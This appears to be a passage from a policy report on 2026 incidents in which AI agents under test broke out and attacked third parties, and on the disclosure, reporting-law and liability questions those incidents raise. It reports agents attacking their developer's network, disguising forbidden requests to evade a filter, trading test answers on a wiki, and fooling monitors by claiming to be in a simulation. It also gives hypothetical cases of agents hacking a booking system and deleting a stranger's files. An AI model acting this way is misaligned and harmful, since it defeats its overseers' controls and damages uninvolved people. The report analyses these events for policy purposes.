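| Anthropic, fourth | January | Own search in August, while preparing for METR | Anthropic, September 9 |
| Google | May | Outside notice at the end of July | News report in September, then confirmation |

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts of who told whom seem to conflict. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it informed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July about what it considers a single issue. Anthropic says it notified Irregular. Both could be true if Irregular checked its other customers' tests after hearing from Anthropic. In that case, OpenAI's disclosure would also have led indirectly to the discovery of the Meta and Google intrusions.

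### Did exposure cause the changes?

OpenAI's emergency measures are weak evidence that exposure changes how developers behave. Its staff began stopping ExploitGym before they knew of any link to Hugging Face, because agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. The company would have had to stop the agents anyway.

OpenAI responded much more strongly after July 20 than it had to earlier alerts. The alerts in June and early July led only to repairs to the package server and a pause of about two days, whereas after July 20 the company blocked the test completely and shut down the models. Only the later response followed confirmed harm to another company. But the agents had also penetrated much further into OpenAI's systems by then, so the company may have been reacting to the danger to itself.

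OpenAI and Anthropic had both started some improvements before anyone traced any harm, so these were not a response to the July disclosures. OpenAI says many of its new alignment methods were in development well before the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April and moved about 150 engineers off product work. The same month, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

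That earlier work largely did not cover tests run by outside companies. After July, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and built a system that blocks escape attempts before they run. It also asked its testing partners to check that each test is sealed before starting it. These measures address the gap found in the July search, so it's reasonable to attribute them to that search.

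The clearest effect of exposure was Anthropic's search, which Anthropic said it began because of OpenAI's disclosure. The intrusions it found had gone unnoticed for up to seven months. The search may not have been a result of deterrence, because OpenAI had shown that a model could leave a test and attack a third party, which gave other developers a reason to check even if they faced no penalty. Anthropic may also have worried that someone else would find the incidents first, but either motive would have led to the same search.

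Exposure also seems to best explain why OpenAI promised a disclosure framework. Employees had apparently known about the wiki since June, but OpenAI made the promise a day after the researchers published.

Google's silence is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack when Google learned of its own case, and Anthropic and Meta followed with their own disclosures within about a week. Google still said nothing for seven weeks. It explained its silence by saying the model had behaved well, but by that reasoning Anthropic could also have withheld its third case, in which the model stopped by itself.

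Customers may eventually add pressure. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that security was becoming more important to companies choosing an AI supplier. If he is right, developers could lose business over poor security, but he gave no sales figures.

### What the reporting laws require

Three laws require, or will soon require, some developers to report serious incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

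| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
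| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Nolan gives the European deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. These come from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, not from Article 55 itself. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

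California probably did not require OpenAI to report the wiki activity. Nobody was hurt, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents did disguise forbidden requests to get past OpenAI's filter, but the rule also requires evidence of a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Trading test answers on a disused wiki is poor evidence of such a risk. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and OpenAI has not named the model. If the rule did apply and OpenAI discovered the activity on June 21, its report was due by July 6.

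The New York law would probably lead to the same answer, with a deadline of June 24, but it was not yet in force. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who found that the state laws arguably did not require a report even for the Hugging Face attack.

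The European case is harder to decide. Thousands of unwanted posts don't obviously amount to serious harm to property. But the five-day deadline might apply if the agents' attempts to tamper with the site were a cyberattack, which one security researcher believes and OpenAI denies. Counting from June 21, OpenAI would have had until June 26, or July 6 under the 15-day rule. It is also unclear whether Article 55 applies to a model that its developer never released.

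OpenAI filed a report, but a company may report out of caution, so the filing doesn't prove that the law required one. The European Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it's also unclear whether the law led OpenAI to report the incident early or OpenAI filed only after the researchers published. The Commission gained the power to fine developers under these rules on August 2, after the wiki activity had ended.

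Reports to a regulator don't necessarily help victims. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the EU filing did not help the wiki's moderator.

Lawmakers responded to the incidents with proposals that differ in whether they cover testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, would require reports of a model hiding its actions from monitoring, among other events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which would exclude most of that summer's incidents. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) instead called for containment standards and disclosure duties specifically for tests.

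### When silence is cheaper

A developer that discovers an incident can disclose it or hope that nobody else finds it. Suppose publicity would cost the developer D in lost business and claims, outsiders have a probability q of exposing the incident anyway, and a developer caught hiding it pays an extra penalty F. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

q > D / (D + F)

If publicity would cost $20 million and the extra penalty for not reporting is California's maximum of $1 million, disclosing saves the developer money only if the chance of exposure is above 95% (20/21). The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, which lowers the threshold to about 6% (20/320). Both thresholds assume that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine. If the law doesn't require a report, as may have been true of the wiki in California, the developer faces no fine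 for not reporting.

F can also include damage to a company's reputation. The accusations of a cover-up over the wiki may have hurt OpenAI more than an early announcement would have. The calculation leaves something out, however, because Anthropic published even though the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. It may have wanted a reputation for candour or felt an obligation to the victims. Few developers have yet faced this choice in public, so it is too early to expect all of them to do the same.

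A developer can also avoid the choice by not looking for incidents. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search its old transcripts doesn't have to report what it would have found there. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could only have added to the embarrassing incidents it knew about. A law could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring regular searches, or by starting the deadline when a careful company would have discovered the incident.

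Developers also have a reason to keep fewer records, because a log that identifies a careless developer can be used against it in court. OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed in May, June and early July is useful to other developers, but would be just as useful to someone suing the company.

The visible trend at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 was towards more monitoring. OpenAI's promise not to keep some business customers' prompts was an exception, but it has an obvious privacy purpose and isn't evidence that the company was avoiding blame.

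Records can also become less informative without anyone intending it. OpenAI found in its own tests that the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, Nolan reported. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because Claude's repeated claims to be in a simulation persuaded them too.

### A claim under the EU's new product liability rules

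Unlike reporting laws, which give governments information, liability laws make someone pay the victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which each member state implements through its own laws, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the directive should make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

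Suppose a company starts selling an AI agent in January 2027. While doing a job for a customer, the agent breaks into a stranger's home storage device and deletes her family photographs. Recovering them costs €5,000. The device recorded the agent's signed identifier, so the owner knows which company made the agent. She doesn't have the agent's logs and can't tell why it attacked her device.

She first has to show that the directive covers her loss. It does, because she is a private individual and the data was not for professional use. A business in her position could not claim, so Hugging Face couldn't have used these rules. The research model that attacked it might also have fallen outside them, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

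Normally she would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The developer holds most of the evidence about the defect and whether it caused the damage. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the session's logs and the results of its safety tests. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The identifier and the device's own records would probably be enough to make the claim plausible.

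If the developer refuses to comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the owner shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, or that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once the owner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. The deletion of a stranger's files by an agent that strays outside its task would fit this description.

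The case is harder when a developer kept no logs. It has none to disclose, so the presumption for refusing disclosure may not apply. The owner could still rely on another rule for claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity. If she showed that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely, the court could presume it. National courts will have to decide how to treat a developer that deleted its logs quickly, and their decisions will affect whether developers benefit from keeping few records.

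The developer can rebut each presumption. It might use its logs to show that the agent never accessed the device and that someone had copied the agent's identifier. It can also argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may limit this defence. If a defect and a third party's actions both contributed to the harm, the developer generally still owes the victim the full amount.

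The presumptions help prove a defect and its effects, but they don't identify whose product did the damage. If the owner knew only that an AI agent had deleted her photographs, she wouldn't know which developer to ask for logs.

### Who should pay?

Victims may not sue even when they know which developer caused the harm. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI and instead formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. State governments applied more pressure. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and on August 24 Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws.

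Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable, as people who keep wild animals are. A victim would have to prove that the developer's model caused the damage, but not that the developer had neglected any precautions. This would remove one reason to keep thin records, since evidence of carelessness would no longer affect whether the developer pays, but developers would still have an incentive to hide which model was responsible.

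Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that the developer was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded the model. They would need to trace the harm to the developer and also learn what it knew and did beforehand, and most of that evidence is in the developer's own files. Calo still expects negligence law to encourage better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

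Slabe proposes a criminal offence modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. A defendant could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, so it would need good records of its safety work. Careful developers would face less risk than under strict liability, but a criminal penalty could make a company more reluctant to admit that a model was its own.

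Others would place responsibility first on whoever was using the agent. Mihailis Diamantis argues that when a company controls an AI and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the AI's conduct as the company's own. Proving who controlled the agent depends on tracing an account to its real user. If that user has a stolen key, the account leads instead to the key's owner, who is also a victim.

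Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Making the user pay would encourage people to supervise their agents, but a user can't retrain the model and may not have expected it to break in. The developer can reduce the risk for everyone but can't see the purpose of every request.

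If the developer and the user were both liable, the person who lost the place could claim from whichever one they could identify, and that party could then seek a contribution from the other. Victims would need less attribution to be paid. The developer and the user would still need logs to divide the damages between them, and a developer that could usually pass the cost to users would have less reason to improve the model.

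Open-weight models complicate all of these schemes. The developer can't monitor private copies, withdraw them or stop someone from removing their safeguards. Making it pay for every harm might lead it to stop releasing weights, even to responsible users, while exempting it entirely would leave it little financial reason to make the original model hard to misuse. Under a fault-based rule, liability could depend on whether the developer had tested for foreseeable misuse before release, but investigators would have to separate flaws in the original weights from those that later changes introduced.

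The EU directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the original developer, is responsible for the software's defects. A model isn't automatically exempt because it is free to download. A developer that charges for it or takes users' personal data in return may be acting commercially, and a model whose licence restricts its use may not count as open source. If someone runs an exempt model at home and misuses it to harm another person, the victim could be left with a claim against the misuser alone.

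A developer or operator without money has little to lose under any of these rules. In the example at the start of the report, with reliable tracing and a $50 million sanction, taking care saved a developer $2.4 million in expected payments. A developer with only $2 million would save at most $96,000 (4.8% × $2 million) from the same safety improvement, even with equally good tracing. A large company could exploit this by running risky agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers could require companies to buy insurance before deploying such agents, so that victims are paid and insurers have a reason to charge careless companies more. This requirement would not deter a criminal who downloads a model and uses it without insurance.
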